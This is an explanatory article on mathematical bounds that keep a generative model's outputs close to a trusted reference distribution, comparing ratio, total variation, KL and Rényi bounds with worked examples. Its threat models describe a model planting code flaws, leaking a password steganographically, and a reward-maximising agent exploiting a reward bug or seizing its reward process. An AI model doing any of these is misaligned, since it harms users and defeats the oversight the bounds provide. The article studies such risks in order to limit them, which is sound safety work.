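# Ratio bounds and total variation bounds between a model's outputs and a safe reference distribution

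## What does it mean for a model to stay close to a safe distribution?

A ratio bound and a total variation bound each limit how far a generative AI model's output probabilities may differ from those of a trusted source, such as a smaller and better understood model. Under a ratio bound, no output may be more than R times as likely from the deployed model as from the trusted source. Under a total variation bound, the probability of any set of outputs may differ between the two by at most δ. Computer scientists have studied these limits as protection against models that copy copyrighted text, plant security holes in code or hide messages in ordinary prose. The mathematics comes from statistics and information theory and predates these uses.

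### Outputs, harm and the reference

Run twice on the same prompt, a generative model may well give two different answers. What stays fixed is how likely each answer is. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and goes on until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text y, made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, is therefore a product:

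q(y) = q(y₁) × q(y₂ | y₁) × … × q(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Every factor also depends on the prompt, but we omit it from the notation because it stays fixed. If a text has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the text has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The model's output distribution, q, is the list of these text probabilities, one for each possible text.

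Nobody can write out that list, because even a short answer has far too many alternatives. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Finding q(y) for one particular text takes little computation, though, because the model computes the token probabilities anyway.

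Let U be the set of harmful outputs and q(U) their total probability, which is the chance that a single random draw from the model is harmful. Measurements support describing harm as a probability rather than as something a model either does or doesn't do. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without wording them to trick the models. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely token at every step, an automated judge found its answer harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random draws per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Even a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query leads to about one harmful answer a day if the model receives a million queries daily.

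To judge whether q(U) is acceptable, we need to compare it with a reference distribution, p, which covers the same outputs and which people have separate reasons to trust. The probability that the reference produces a harmful output, p(U), is the baseline risk.

The reference can be a small model. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, suggest one that is not very capable, reasoning that its answers are unlikely to contain hard-to-detect harm. The reference can also be a model whose entire training data has been checked. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, imagine a small "golden dataset", checked to ensure that everything in it is free of copyright or properly licensed. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, built a model close to this, TinyComma 1.8B. It was trained only on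 openly licensed text (169.5 billion tokens) and serves as the reference for far larger models such as Llama 3.1 70B.

The reference can also be a person. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) describe a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. These lowest values usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the program lets the human decide. If the set contains an accurate model of the demonstrator, the program is never more likely to take an action on its own than the human would be to take it. Cohen and colleagues also prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the human acting throughout, its probability with the program acting has an upper limit too.

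None of these references is harmless, since small models make mistakes and people do harmful things. The bounds only require a reference for which p(U) is low for the harm at issue.

### Why compare distributions when one could inspect outputs?

A filter that reads each answer and blocks the bad ones would be simpler, and it is the sensible tool for many harms. It fails when nothing visible in the answer reveals the harm. Kalai and colleagues have in mind code with a deliberately planted vulnerability, and text or images that carry a hidden message (steganography). They cite results from cryptography and computer security showing that no inspector, however capable, can reliably detect such things in general. These are worst-case results, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing an answer often destroys a hidden message, though some newer hiding techniques survive it.

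Suppose, to adapt an example of theirs, that a model leaks a ten-letter password through the seventeenth letter of each of ten successive sentences, all of which read normally. The harmful set U consists of all the texts whose seventeenth letters spell the password. A reference distribution with no information about the password produces a text in U only by chance. If each letter has a one-in-26 chance of matching (real letter frequencies are less even), that probability is about 7 in a quadrillion. Under a ratio bound with R = 1,000, the model can then leak the password this way with a probability of at most about 7 in a trillion. The bound holds even if nobody applying it knows the password, the hiding scheme, or that there is a message.

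To measure risk directly, Nazeri and colleagues compute limits on q(U) for a given model and prompt, and Angell and colleagues estimate q(U) from samples. Both methods need a judge, such as a trained classifier, that can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones. A ratio bound needs no judge because it holds for every set U at once, including sets that nobody has thought of.

However, U must be a set of outputs, and some harms don't fit that description. Kalai and colleagues name societal harms and harms that arise from several interactions together rather than from any single answer. The bound can account for degrees of harm if we replace U with a score h(y) that is zero for harmless outputs and higher for worse ones. The average score under q is then at most R times the average score under p.

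### The two bounds in symbols

The deployed model q satisfies a ratio bound with factor R, relative to the reference p, if

q(y) ≤ R · p(y) for every output y.

This condition applies to single outputs, but safety concerns sets of outputs, such as all the ways to write the flawed program or all the texts that leak the password. A two-line proof shows that the condition holds for every single output exactly when it holds for every set of outputs.

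- If q(y) ≤ R · p(y) for every y, then adding up both sides over the outputs in U gives q(U) ≤ R · p(U).
- If q(U) ≤ R · p(U) for every set U, then choosing a set with the single member y gives q(y) ≤ R · p(y).

Many papers give the logarithm of R instead of R. The max-divergence of q from p is the logarithm of the smallest R for which the ratio bound holds, and this R is the largest value of q(y)/p(y) over all y. In base 2 the unit is the bit, so R = 2 is one bit and R = 1,024 is ten bits. In *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, van Erven and Harremoës (2012) treat the same quantity as the member of the Rényi divergence family with order infinity. They use natural logarithms, so one bit appears there as about 0.69.

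If q gives some output a positive probability and p gives it none, no finite R satisfies the bound. This seldom happens with language models, because the standard final step, a softmax, gives every token a positive probability. The ratio can still be enormous if p gives an output a very small probability.

Total variation distance uses subtraction where the ratio bound uses division. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that q and p give to any one event A:

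TV(q, p) = max over A of |q(A) − p(A)| = ½ · Σ |q(y) − p(y)|

The total variation distance TV(q, p) is the largest difference between the probabilities that q and p assign to any event. It also equals ½ the sum of |q(x) − p(x)| over all outputs x. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives both forms. They agree because the event with the largest difference is the set of all outputs that q makes more likely than p does. Each distribution adds up to 1, so q's excess on those outputs equals its shortfall on the rest. The sum therefore counts the same amount twice, and the ½ corrects for this. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no output in common. A total variation bound with allowance δ requires that TV(q, p) ≤ δ.

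Gibbs and Su also give a more concrete interpretation. If one output is drawn from q and one from p, with the draws linked so that they match as often as possible, the total variation distance is the probability that they differ. At δ = 0.01, with this linking, replacing the reference with the deployed model would change only one answer in a hundred.

Some authors, including van Erven and Harremoës, leave out the ½, so their distances are twice as large. It helps to check the convention when comparing papers.

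### A worked example

Take a prompt that asks for a short program, and pretend that only three outputs are possible.

| Output | Reference p | Deployed q | Ratio q/p | Difference q − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain program | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.25 | +0.15 |
| Program with comments | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.59 | −0.16 |
| Program with a planted flaw | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.00 | +0.01 |

The largest ratio is 2, so the ratio bound holds with R = 2 and the max-divergence is one bit. The absolute differences add up to 0.32, so the total variation distance is half that, 0.16. If the flawed program has no comments, the event "the program has no comments" attains this distance, with probability 0.77 under q and 0.61 under p.

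The flawed program alone determines R, but it contributes only 0.01 of the total variation distance of 0.16. Nearly all of that distance comes from a harmless change in commenting style.

### One-sided and relative

Now suppose the deployed model stops writing comments altogether, so that its probabilities are 0.98, 0 and 0.02. The ratios become 1.63, 0 and 2, so R is still 2, but the total variation distance rises from 0.16 to 0.39. The ratio bound is one-sided because it only limits how much likelier an output may become. Any output can still become rarer under q or disappear. Total variation distance is symmetric and counts decreases in probability as well as increases. The one-sidedness of the ratio bound is mostly good for safety, because it allows harmful outputs to become rarer. But a small R is no evidence that the deployed model has kept all the good behaviour of the reference.

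The ratio bound also limits risk only relative to the baseline. With R = 2, a baseline risk of one in a billion can rise to at most two in a billion, which is excellent, but a baseline risk of 0.01 can rise to 0.02, which may be too high. If the baseline risk is 0.5, the upper limit is 1 and the bound rules nothing out. Whether a given R is safe therefore depends on the baseline risk p(U), which varies with the prompt. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings of a request can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Vyas and colleagues discuss the extreme case of a prompt that contains a copyrighted text and an instruction to print it. A model that never saw the text in training will still print it, so the baseline risk is high and the deployed model can print it too without breaking the bound. They regard this as the right result, much as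 nobody blames a word processor for what its user pastes into it. That seems fair for copyright, but it is much less reassuring that the bound also permits the deployed model to write malware when a prompt makes the reference model likely to do so.

Finally, a model may decline to answer. The bounds treat abstention as a separate outcome, written ⊥, which belongs to no harmful set and so counts as safe. A model that always answers cannot have R below 1, because its probabilities and the reference's both add up to 1, and it has R = 1 only if it matches the reference exactly. A model that abstains half the time and otherwise draws its answers from p has R = 0.5. One that always abstains has R = 0 but is useless. In total variation distance, however, the model that abstains half the time is 0.5 away from a reference that always answers, even though none of its answers is more likely than under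 the reference.

### Where the ratio bound came from

The ratio bound entered generative AI through work on copyright. Vyas and colleagues wanted developers to be able to train a model on protected works without the model reproducing them. Their condition, near access-freeness, requires the model to stay within k bits of another model that had no access to the work in question. When closeness is measured by max-divergence, k bits means a ratio bound with R = 2ᵏ, and their paper includes a short argument that extends the bound from single outputs to whole events. A relative standard suits copyright law because the law tolerates a resemblance that arises by chance. The definition also allows other measures of closeness. Work by He and colleagues mainly uses KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio, whereas max-divergence takes its largest value. They present their method as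 suitable wherever a capable generator has to stay near a trusted reference.

Kalai and colleagues extended the idea from accidental copying to deliberate sabotage, where the model itself may be the adversary. They call q "R-risky relative to p" when q(y) ≤ R · p(y) for every y, which is the ratio bound. From it they develop consensus robustness, for when several models are available and nobody knows which are safe. It requires the risk q(U) of every set U to be at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, for a chosen s. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), modifies their sampling procedure so that it also identifies models that are unsafe to sample from on a given task.

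## How much harm can each guarantee let through?

Applied to a harmful set U, each guarantee puts an upper limit on the chance that a single answer is harmful:

- ratio bound: q(U) ≤ R · p(U)
- total variation bound: q(U) ≤ p(U) + δ

The second line holds because the bound applies to every event, including "the answer is harmful". The ratio bound limits the model's risk to a multiple of the baseline risk, while the total variation bound limits it to the baseline risk plus a fixed amount. For rare harms, that fixed amount can be much larger than the baseline risk.

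### A one-in-a-billion harm

Suppose the harm is a hidden security flaw that appears in one in a billion programs drawn from the reference distribution. One deployed model satisfies a ratio bound with R = 8, another satisfies a total variation bound with δ = 0.01, and each writes a million programs.

Under the ratio bound, the risk per program is at most 8 in a billion. In a million programs, the expected number of flawed ones is therefore at most 0.008, and the chance of even one is less than 1%. Under the total variation bound, the risk per program can reach 0.010000001, and the expected number of flawed programs in a million can reach 10,000. Here, an allowance of one percentage point permits over a million times as much harm as an eightfold increase, though it may sound stricter.

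Better proofs would not lower these limits, because some models reach them. One model reaches the ratio limit by making every flawed program eight times as likely and everything else very slightly less likely. Another reaches the total variation limit by shifting 0.01 of probability from sound programs to flawed ones. Lowering the total variation limit to 0.008 flawed programs would require a δ of 7 in a billion, which would keep the deployed model so close to the reference that there would be little point in deploying it.

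To confirm with 95% confidence that the baseline risk is at most one in a billion, a tester would have to draw about three billion answers and find no harmful ones. Angell and colleagues have a faster method. They draw answers from a version of the model that they have deliberately made unsafe, and weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. With 500 draws, they can estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand, which is still 100,000 times larger than one in a billion.

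A baseline risk as low as one in a billion therefore has to be justified by an argument about the reference. Such an argument is plausible for deliberate sabotage. Kalai and colleagues expect safe models to be extremely unlikely to pursue goals such as planting a flaw, so they find a multiplicative increase in risk tolerable. The argument is much weaker for harms that an ordinary request can bring out. If a harmful answer turns up within 10,000 draws, as it did for many requests in the tests by Angell and colleagues, the baseline risk is almost certainly far above one in a billion. At a baseline of one in ten thousand, the ratio bound allows up to 800 harmful answers in a million, which may still be too many, and the total variation bound allows up to 10,100.

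### A common harm, and the crossover

Now suppose the harm is a factual error, which the reference makes in 20% of its answers. The ratio bound gives a limit of 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, which is above 1 and so permits a model that is wrong every time. The total variation bound still limits the error rate to 21%.

Somewhere between these two cases the bounds must give the same limit. Setting them equal gives the crossover:

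R · p(U) = p(U) + δ

(R − 1) · p(U) = δ

p(U) = δ / (R − 1)

With R = 8 and δ = 0.01, the two bounds are equal at a baseline risk of 0.01/7, or about 0.14% (one harmful answer in 700), where both allow a risk of about 1.14%. The ratio bound is stricter for rarer harms, and the total variation bound is stricter for more common ones.

| Baseline risk | Harmful answers per million from the reference | Most allowed by R = 8 | Most allowed by δ = 0.01 |
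|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 0.008 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 8 | 10,001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 800 | 10,100 |
| 0.143% (crossover) | 1,429 | 11,429 | 11,429 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| 12.5% | 125,000 | 1,000,000 | 135,000 |
| 20% | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 210,000 |

The crossover depends on R and δ. If δ stays at 0.01, it rises to 1% for R = 2 and falls to 0.001% for R = 1,001. The ratio bound stops limiting harm once the baseline reaches 1/R, which is 12.5% for R = 8. Kalai and colleagues therefore require the safe models' risk to be far below 1/R.

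A model can satisfy both bounds. Each harm is then subject to the lower of the two limits, which comes from the ratio bound for rare sabotage and from the total variation bound for everyday mistakes.

The limits also apply to harm that appears only after the model has answered, such as when someone translates the text, summarises it or runs the program. *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* (Vandenbroucque, Esposito and Gastpar, 2026) starts from the data-processing inequality, a standard result which implies that applying the same processing to both models' outputs cannot increase the max-divergence or the total variation distance. U can therefore be a set of consequences, such as "the program leaks a customer's data", as long as the later processing doesn't depend on which model produced the answer.

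### What does one bound imply about the other?

A ratio bound always implies some total variation bound. Let A be any event that is likelier under q than under p. The ratio bound gives q(A) ≤ R · p(A), so p(A) is at least q(A)/R. Therefore

q(A) − p(A) ≤ q(A) − q(A)/R = q(A) · (1 − 1/R) ≤ 1 − 1/R.

Events that become rarer don't need a separate bound, because the opposite event becomes more likely by the same amount. The total variation distance is therefore at most 1 − 1/R. This limit is 0.5 for R = 2 and 0.875 for R = 8, which is weak because the distance can never exceed 1. To guarantee a total variation distance of at most 0.01 through a ratio bound alone, R would have to be about 1.01.

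The limit 1 − 1/R is tight, because it is reached when the deployed model is the reference conditioned on a set S of outputs whose total probability under the reference is 1/R. The deployed model then never produces anything outside S and makes every output in S R times as likely, so the ratio bound holds with factor R. Its output falls in S with probability 1, compared with 1/R for the reference, so the total variation distance is 1 − 1/R.

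Conditioning of this kind is common in practice, because a filter does it whenever it rejects an answer and draws again. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a work on safety training for reasoning models, uses a filtered version of the reference as its training target. The total variation distance between the filtered and unfiltered references is one minus the share of answers that the filter accepts. If the filter accepts half the answers, the filtered reference has R = 2 and a total variation distance of 0.5. This distance is large, even though the filter's whole purpose may be to remove harmful answers.

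But a total variation bound δ above zero, however small, does not imply any particular finite ratio bound R for all references. Suppose the reference gives an output y a tiny probability t, and the model's distribution differs only in that δ of probability is moved from other outputs onto y. The total variation distance is exactly δ, but the model is (t + δ)/t = 1 + δ/t times as likely as the reference to produce y. This ratio grows without limit as t shrinks.

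A language model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, so t cannot shrink forever and R does have a limit. The proof in the first version of *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* (2026) shows that R is at most 1 + δ/p_min, where p_min is the smallest probability that the reference gives to any output. But there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, so the reference must give at least one of them a probability of 10⁻⁴⁵⁰ or less. With δ = 0.01, the bound on R is then at least about 10⁴⁴⁸.

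The same failure can occur even when every output the model can produce is possible under the reference. Sason and Verdú (2016), in *f-Divergence Inequalities via Functional Domination*, point out that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation while their KL divergence is finite but arbitrarily large. Max-divergence is never smaller than KL divergence, so it can be just as large. Sason (2015), in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence*, had already noted the problem and derived bounds for finite sets of outputs.

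A total variation bound of δ still gives a weaker guarantee, which limits how often the deployed model's outputs break a ratio bound. Let B be the set of all outputs that are more than R times as likely under the deployed model q as under the safe reference p. Then p(B) is at most q(B)/R, and the total variation bound requires q(B) − p(B) ≤ δ, so q(B) ≤ δ · R/(R − 1). With δ = 0.01 and R = 8, at most 1.14% of the deployed model's answers break the eightfold limit. How much harm this allows depends on what those answers contain.

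### One per cent, all of it copied

The figure of 10,000 flawed programs is a worst case, which assumes that the whole allowance of 0.01 goes to flawed programs. It might instead go to a harmless difference, such as more frequent semicolons. The actual harm depends on whether anything pushes the allowance towards harmful outputs, and Vyas and colleagues describe an ordinary process that can do so.

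Their example splits a training set in half and trains one model on each half. Each half contains copyrighted works that the other lacks. Suppose the total variation distance between the two models is 0.01, and this entire 1% consists of verbatim copying, with each model printing protected text memorised from its own half in one answer out of a hundred. By the usual standards, the models are nearly identical. Vyas and colleagues remark that many applications could tolerate a 1% loss of performance, but that printing protected text 1% of the time would very likely be unacceptable, for instance because of legal liability.

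A third model combines these two, keeping only what both would write. It prints the protected texts with a probability exponentially small in their length, but is still about 0.01 away from each of the original models. The original models are also that far from each other, so the distances alone can't show which one of the three is clean.

The ratios distinguish them. The combined model makes no output more than about 1.01 times as likely as either original does. Between the two originals, the ratio for a memorised text is extremely large, because a model that never saw the text would reproduce it only by a very unlikely chance. This happens without an attacker, because memorisation alone concentrates the difference on outputs that one model produces and the other almost never does.

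### What happens when an agent maximises reward?

Deliberate optimisation can concentrate the difference even more. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number computed by a formula or model that seldom captures everything its designers want. Developers therefore often limit how far the agent may move from a trusted policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

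In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) mainly study limits on KL divergence and the problems that arise when the reference only imitates the trusted policy. They also ask whether KL divergence is the wrong measure, and conclude that total variation would be much worse. A limit on total variation fails even if the reference copies the trusted policy perfectly.

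The theorem concerns the agent that earns the highest expected reward among all agents within a given total variation distance of the reference. Compared with the reference, this agent raises the probability only of reward-optimal actions, meaning actions for which no alternative leads to a higher expected reward. This is a problem when the highest reward comes from behaviour that nobody wants, such as an agent taking control of the process that computes its reward, because every increase in probability then goes to the behaviour that the limit was meant to prevent.

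The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction. (The paper's distance lacks the factor ½, but the argument is the same.)

1. Suppose the best permitted agent has raised the probability of an action a that is not optimal. Then at least one complete course of events beginning with a is likelier under the agent than under the reference. Call it s.
2. Since a is not optimal, a better action exists. Let s′ be a course of events that begins with this better action and continues with optimal actions to the end.
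3. Move a small amount of probability, ε, from s to s′. The agent had been choosing s too often compared with the reference, so the removal reduces the sum of absolute differences by ε. The addition to s′ increases that sum by at most ε. The agent is therefore no further from the reference than before.
4. The expected reward has gone up. But the agent was supposed to have the highest expected reward of all permitted agents, so the assumption in step 1 is false.

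Step 3 matters most because moving 0.01 of probability adds at most 0.01 to the total variation distance, whether the reference chooses the destination output every day or once in a billion years. An agent maximizing reward therefore does best by moving all of that probability to the output with the highest reward. A ratio bound instead limits the probability of each output y to R · p(y), where p(y) is its probability under the reference, so the limit is close to zero for an output the reference almost never chooses.

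Suppose a model can give a useful answer, a mediocre answer, or an answer that exploits a bug in the reward formula and does damage. The last two columns show the policy with the highest average reward under each bound.

| Answer | Reward | Reference | Best policy with δ = 0.01 | Best policy with R = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.7 | 0.600000000 | 0.600000000 | 0.999999992 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.399999999 | 0.389999999 | 0 |
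| Exploit | 1.0 | 0.000000001 | 0.010000001 | 0.000000008 |

With the total variation bound, the exploit becomes ten million times as likely, the useful answer becomes no more likely, and the average reward rises from 0.62 to 0.625. With the ratio bound, the exploit becomes eight times as likely but its probability remains negligible, and useful answers replace nearly all the mediocre ones, which raises the average reward to 0.70. The ratio-bounded policy is much safer, even though its total variation distance from the reference is 0.4, forty times that of the other policy.

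The last column follows a procedure from *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus, 2018). It ranks the actions by estimated value and, starting with the highest, gives each as much probability as its ceiling allows until none is left. The paper uses ratio limits for a different reason, which is to guard against estimation error. Its agent learns from a finite record of past behaviour and estimates the value of rare actions poorly, because the typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. A rare action may therefore look excellent through luck. A total variation limit lets the agent put a lot of probability on such an action, whereas a ratio limit caps that probability at a fixed multiple of the action's frequency in the record.

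They tested this on a simulated two-armed bandit, in which a program repeatedly chooses between two options with random payoffs. One version of the program kept each option's probability between 0.5 and 1.5 times its previous value. Another had a total variation limit of 0.25. By their conversion formula, every policy that satisfies the first limit also satisfies the second, so the comparison isolates what the ratio limit adds. When the better option had the noisier payoffs, the ratio-limited program had the best early results of all the methods compared. When the better option had the steadier payoffs, all the methods learned quickly and the ratio-limited one was slightly slower. The experiment tests learning from limited data in a very small problem, so it is weak evidence about catastrophic harm. It does show that the same weakness of total variation can cause trouble even when the reward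 is correctly specified.

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues describes an agent that maximises expected reward perfectly within its constraint, and real training falls short of that. Their experiments with a language model used a KL constraint, so they don't measure how a trained model would behave under a total variation bound. But a better optimiser comes closer to the worst case, so the theorem does rule out relying on a small δ as protection against an agent that is good at finding flaws in its reward.

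### Where total variation is the better measure

Total variation is often the more useful bound for the many purposes that don't depend on one-in-a-billion events. Its first advantage is that it limits loss of quality. Suppose 90% of the reference's answers are good. With δ = 0.01, at least 89% of the deployed model's answers are good too. A ratio bound with R = 8 allows up to 8 × 10% = 80% of answers to be bad, so it guarantees only 20% good ones. If 87% of the reference's answers were good, the ratio bound would not guarantee any good answers. For this reason, Vyas and colleagues use both measures in their main results, with a ratio bound to limit copying and total variation to measure how much the protection degrades the model.

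The bound covers scores as well as events. Let s(y) be any score between 0 and 1, such as a rating for rudeness or accuracy. Only outputs that q makes more likely than p does can raise the average score. Since the score is at most 1, the rise is at most the total extra probability that q gives those outputs, which is the total variation distance. *ThinkSafe* includes a short proof along these lines. The same reasoning limits how far the average can fall.

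The same bound applies to averages over many prompts. If the distance is 0.03 on a third of all prompts and zero on the rest, the average distance is 0.01, so the average score changes by at most 0.01. A company that tracks its overall rate of wrong or rude answers could use such a bound directly. Averaging is a drawback for rare and severe harms, because a single prompt with a large distance barely changes the average when thousands of others have none.

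Total variation is also fairly easy to estimate. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in the notation used here, it equals half the average of |q(y)/p(y) − 1| over outputs drawn from the reference. It also equals the average of a term that is 1 − q(y)/p(y) for outputs that q makes rarer and zero for all others. This term always lies between 0 and 1, so its average over 10,000 draws has a standard error of at most 0.005. This method can't estimate the smallest valid R, because the output with the largest ratio may never appear in the sample.

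The symmetry of total variation is not always an advantage, because the bound also limits decreases in harm. If the reference makes errors in 20% of its answers and δ is 0.01, the deployed model must make errors in at least 19%. *SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) gives a general version of this limit for image generators, in which the average unsafety score on a prompt can fall by no more than the total variation distance from the original generator. A large reduction in a frequent harm therefore requires a large distance.

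Their system shows how far the output distribution can shift. A language model rewrites risky prompts into safer ones, the unmodified generator produces the image, and a second model checks the result and triggers another attempt if necessary. On one set of risky prompts, the inappropriate-content score of one generator fell from 0.51 to 0.04. By their inequality, the average total variation distance on those prompts must have been at least the size of that drop, 0.47. On ordinary prompts, a standard measure of how well images match their descriptions barely changed, from 33.42 to 33.36, because the system intervenes only where it rates the risk as high.

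A total variation bound of 0.01 on every prompt would have ruled out this improvement, but a ratio bound with R ≈ 2 would allow it. If 51% of the reference's pictures for a prompt are inappropriate, discarding them and redrawing makes each remaining picture about twice as likely.

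## Do KL and Rényi bounds protect as well as a ratio bound?

Developers who fine-tune a language model usually impose neither a ratio bound nor a total variation bound. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score highly on it. As a safeguard, they subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference, typically the same language model before this stage. Most practical implementations base the penalty on KL divergence, according to *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026):

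KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log(q(y)/p(y))

In the earlier example of three programs, the max-divergence is one bit, but the KL divergence is only 0.086 bits because the planted flaw's log-ratio of 1 has a weight of 0.02.

### How much harm fits into K bits?

Suppose that KL(q‖p) is at most K bits, and that we record only whether each output is harmful. Discarding the other details is a form of processing, so by the data-processing inequality it can't increase the divergence. With a = q(U) and b = p(U), this gives

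a · log(a/b) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ K.

Now split up the logarithms. The terms a · log a and (1 − a) · log(1 − a) add up to at least −1, since a yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit of uncertainty. The term (1 − a) · log(1/(1 − b)) is never negative, so we can drop it. What remains is a · log(1/b) − 1 ≤ K, or

q(U) ≤ (K + 1) / log(1/p(U)).

For a baseline risk of one in a billion, log(1/p(U)) is about 29.9, so a budget of 3 bits limits the risk to 4/29.9, or about 13%. Solving the original inequality exactly gives a limit of 11.8%. A model can reach this limit by planting the flaw in 11.8% of its programs and otherwise behaving like the reference.

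This weakness arises because the limit depends on the logarithm of the baseline risk. Making the flaw a thousand times rarer under the reference, at one in a trillion, only lowers the formula's limit from 13% to 10%. The baseline risk would have to be about 10⁻⁹³ to bring the exact limit down to 1%. A smaller budget helps more, but even 0.01 bits lets the risk reach 0.057%, over 500,000 times the original baseline of one in a billion.

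For common harms, a small KL divergence is more useful. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √(κ/2), where κ is the KL divergence in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies this to the rate at which a judge labels answers harmful, averaged over many prompts. If the average KL divergence is 0.02 nats, the rate can change by at most 10 percentage points.

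That limit covers only the kind of prompt on which the KL divergence is small. The same work notes that a penalty computed with one context during training gives no bound for plain chat. It also shows that some changes to a model's internal parameters barely increase the KL divergence on the training prompts, so training can make those changes large.

### From KL to max-divergence

The Rényi divergences connect KL divergence and max-divergence through a number α, called the order. For α above 1,

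D_α(q‖p) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ q(y) · (q(y)/p(y))^(α−1).

At α = 2, this is the logarithm of the average ratio. Higher orders give large ratios more weight. The formula approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, and max-divergence as α goes to infinity. D_α never falls as α rises, so a limit of 3 bits on max-divergence also limits every lower order to 3 bits, but a limit of 3 bits on a lower order does not guarantee that max-divergence stays within 3 bits.

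The event bound follows from the same step as before. Recording only whether the output is harmful can't increase D_α, so the harmful part of the sum must satisfy q(U)^α / p(U)^(α−1) ≤ 2^((α−1)D), where D is the budget in bits. Solving for q(U) gives

q(U) ≤ (2^D · p(U))^((α−1)/α).

Mironov (2017) proves this "probability preservation" property in *Rényi Differential Privacy* using Hölder's inequality. At infinite order, the outer exponent is 1 and the formula is the ratio bound with R = 2^D. At α = 2, the exponent is ½, so the bound is a square root. As α approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and the bound approaches 1, so KL divergence needs its own formula.

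The table applies a budget of 3 bits to each measure, with a baseline risk of one in a billion.

| Measure limited to 3 bits | Highest risk allowed | Flawed programs per million |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | about 13% | 134,000 |
| Rényi, α = 1.5 | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| Rényi, α = 2 | 0.009% | 89 |
| Rényi, α = 3 | 0.0004% | 4 |
| Rényi, α = 10 | 52 in a billion | 0.05 |
| Max-divergence | 8 in a billion | 0.008 |

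KL divergence can be small even when one output's ratio is huge, because it takes the logarithm of each ratio and weights it by how often the output occurs. An output that becomes 100 million times as likely has a log-ratio of about 27 bits, and if it makes up a tenth of the answers, it adds under 3 bits to the average. Rényi divergence of order 2 uses an average of the ratios themselves rather than their logarithms, so the same output would add 10 million to an average that may not exceed 8. But it still weights each ratio by frequency, so an output that occurs once in 100,000 answers can have a ratio of several hundred thousand. Max-divergence does not average over outputs, so a bound on it limits the ratio of every output equally, however rare.

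At any finite order above 1, the increase a Rényi bound permits also depends on the event's baseline probability. In Mironov's example, the order α is 10 and the divergence is 0.1 nats. An event with baseline probability 0.5 can then become 1.17 times as likely (0.586), one with probability 0.001 slightly more than twice as likely, and one with probability one in a million 4.36 times as likely. A max-divergence bound of 0.1 would limit all three increases to a factor of about 1.11. Mironov calls the Rényi guarantee more onerous to apply because one has to estimate the baseline probability to judge whether the added risk is tolerable.

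### When is the average close to the maximum?

If the log-ratio hardly varied from one output to the next, its average and its maximum would nearly coincide, and a KL budget would work almost like a ratio bound. Vyas and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose the log-ratio of an output drawn from q lies within a fraction ε of its average, except with probability δ. (This ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy.) Then

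q(U) ≤ 2^((1+ε)K) · p(U) + δ.

This holds because the harmful outputs fall into two groups. Those with a log-ratio of at most (1 + ε)K satisfy a ratio bound with factor 2^((1+ε)K), and the rest have a total probability of at most δ.

Even for long texts, where this assumption seems most plausible, the log-ratio can vary widely around its average. A text's log-ratio is the sum of one contribution per token, and the ups and downs partly cancel. But if the contributions are small and independent, their variance is twice their mean in natural units. The total then has a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of about √(2.9 · K) bits, however long the text is. For K = 3, the standard deviation is 2.9 bits, about as large as the average.

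The lemma still helps. Setting the threshold at 15 bits (ε = 4) gives δ ≈ 0.000023 and a factor of 32,768, which limits the probability of our one-in-a-billion flaw to about 0.006%. This limit is over 2,000 times smaller than 13%, but about 7,000 times larger than the 8 in a billion under max-divergence. With K = 100, the spread is only 17% of the average, but a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ or more is tolerable only if the reference would almost never produce the harm, such as reproducing a long text word for word.

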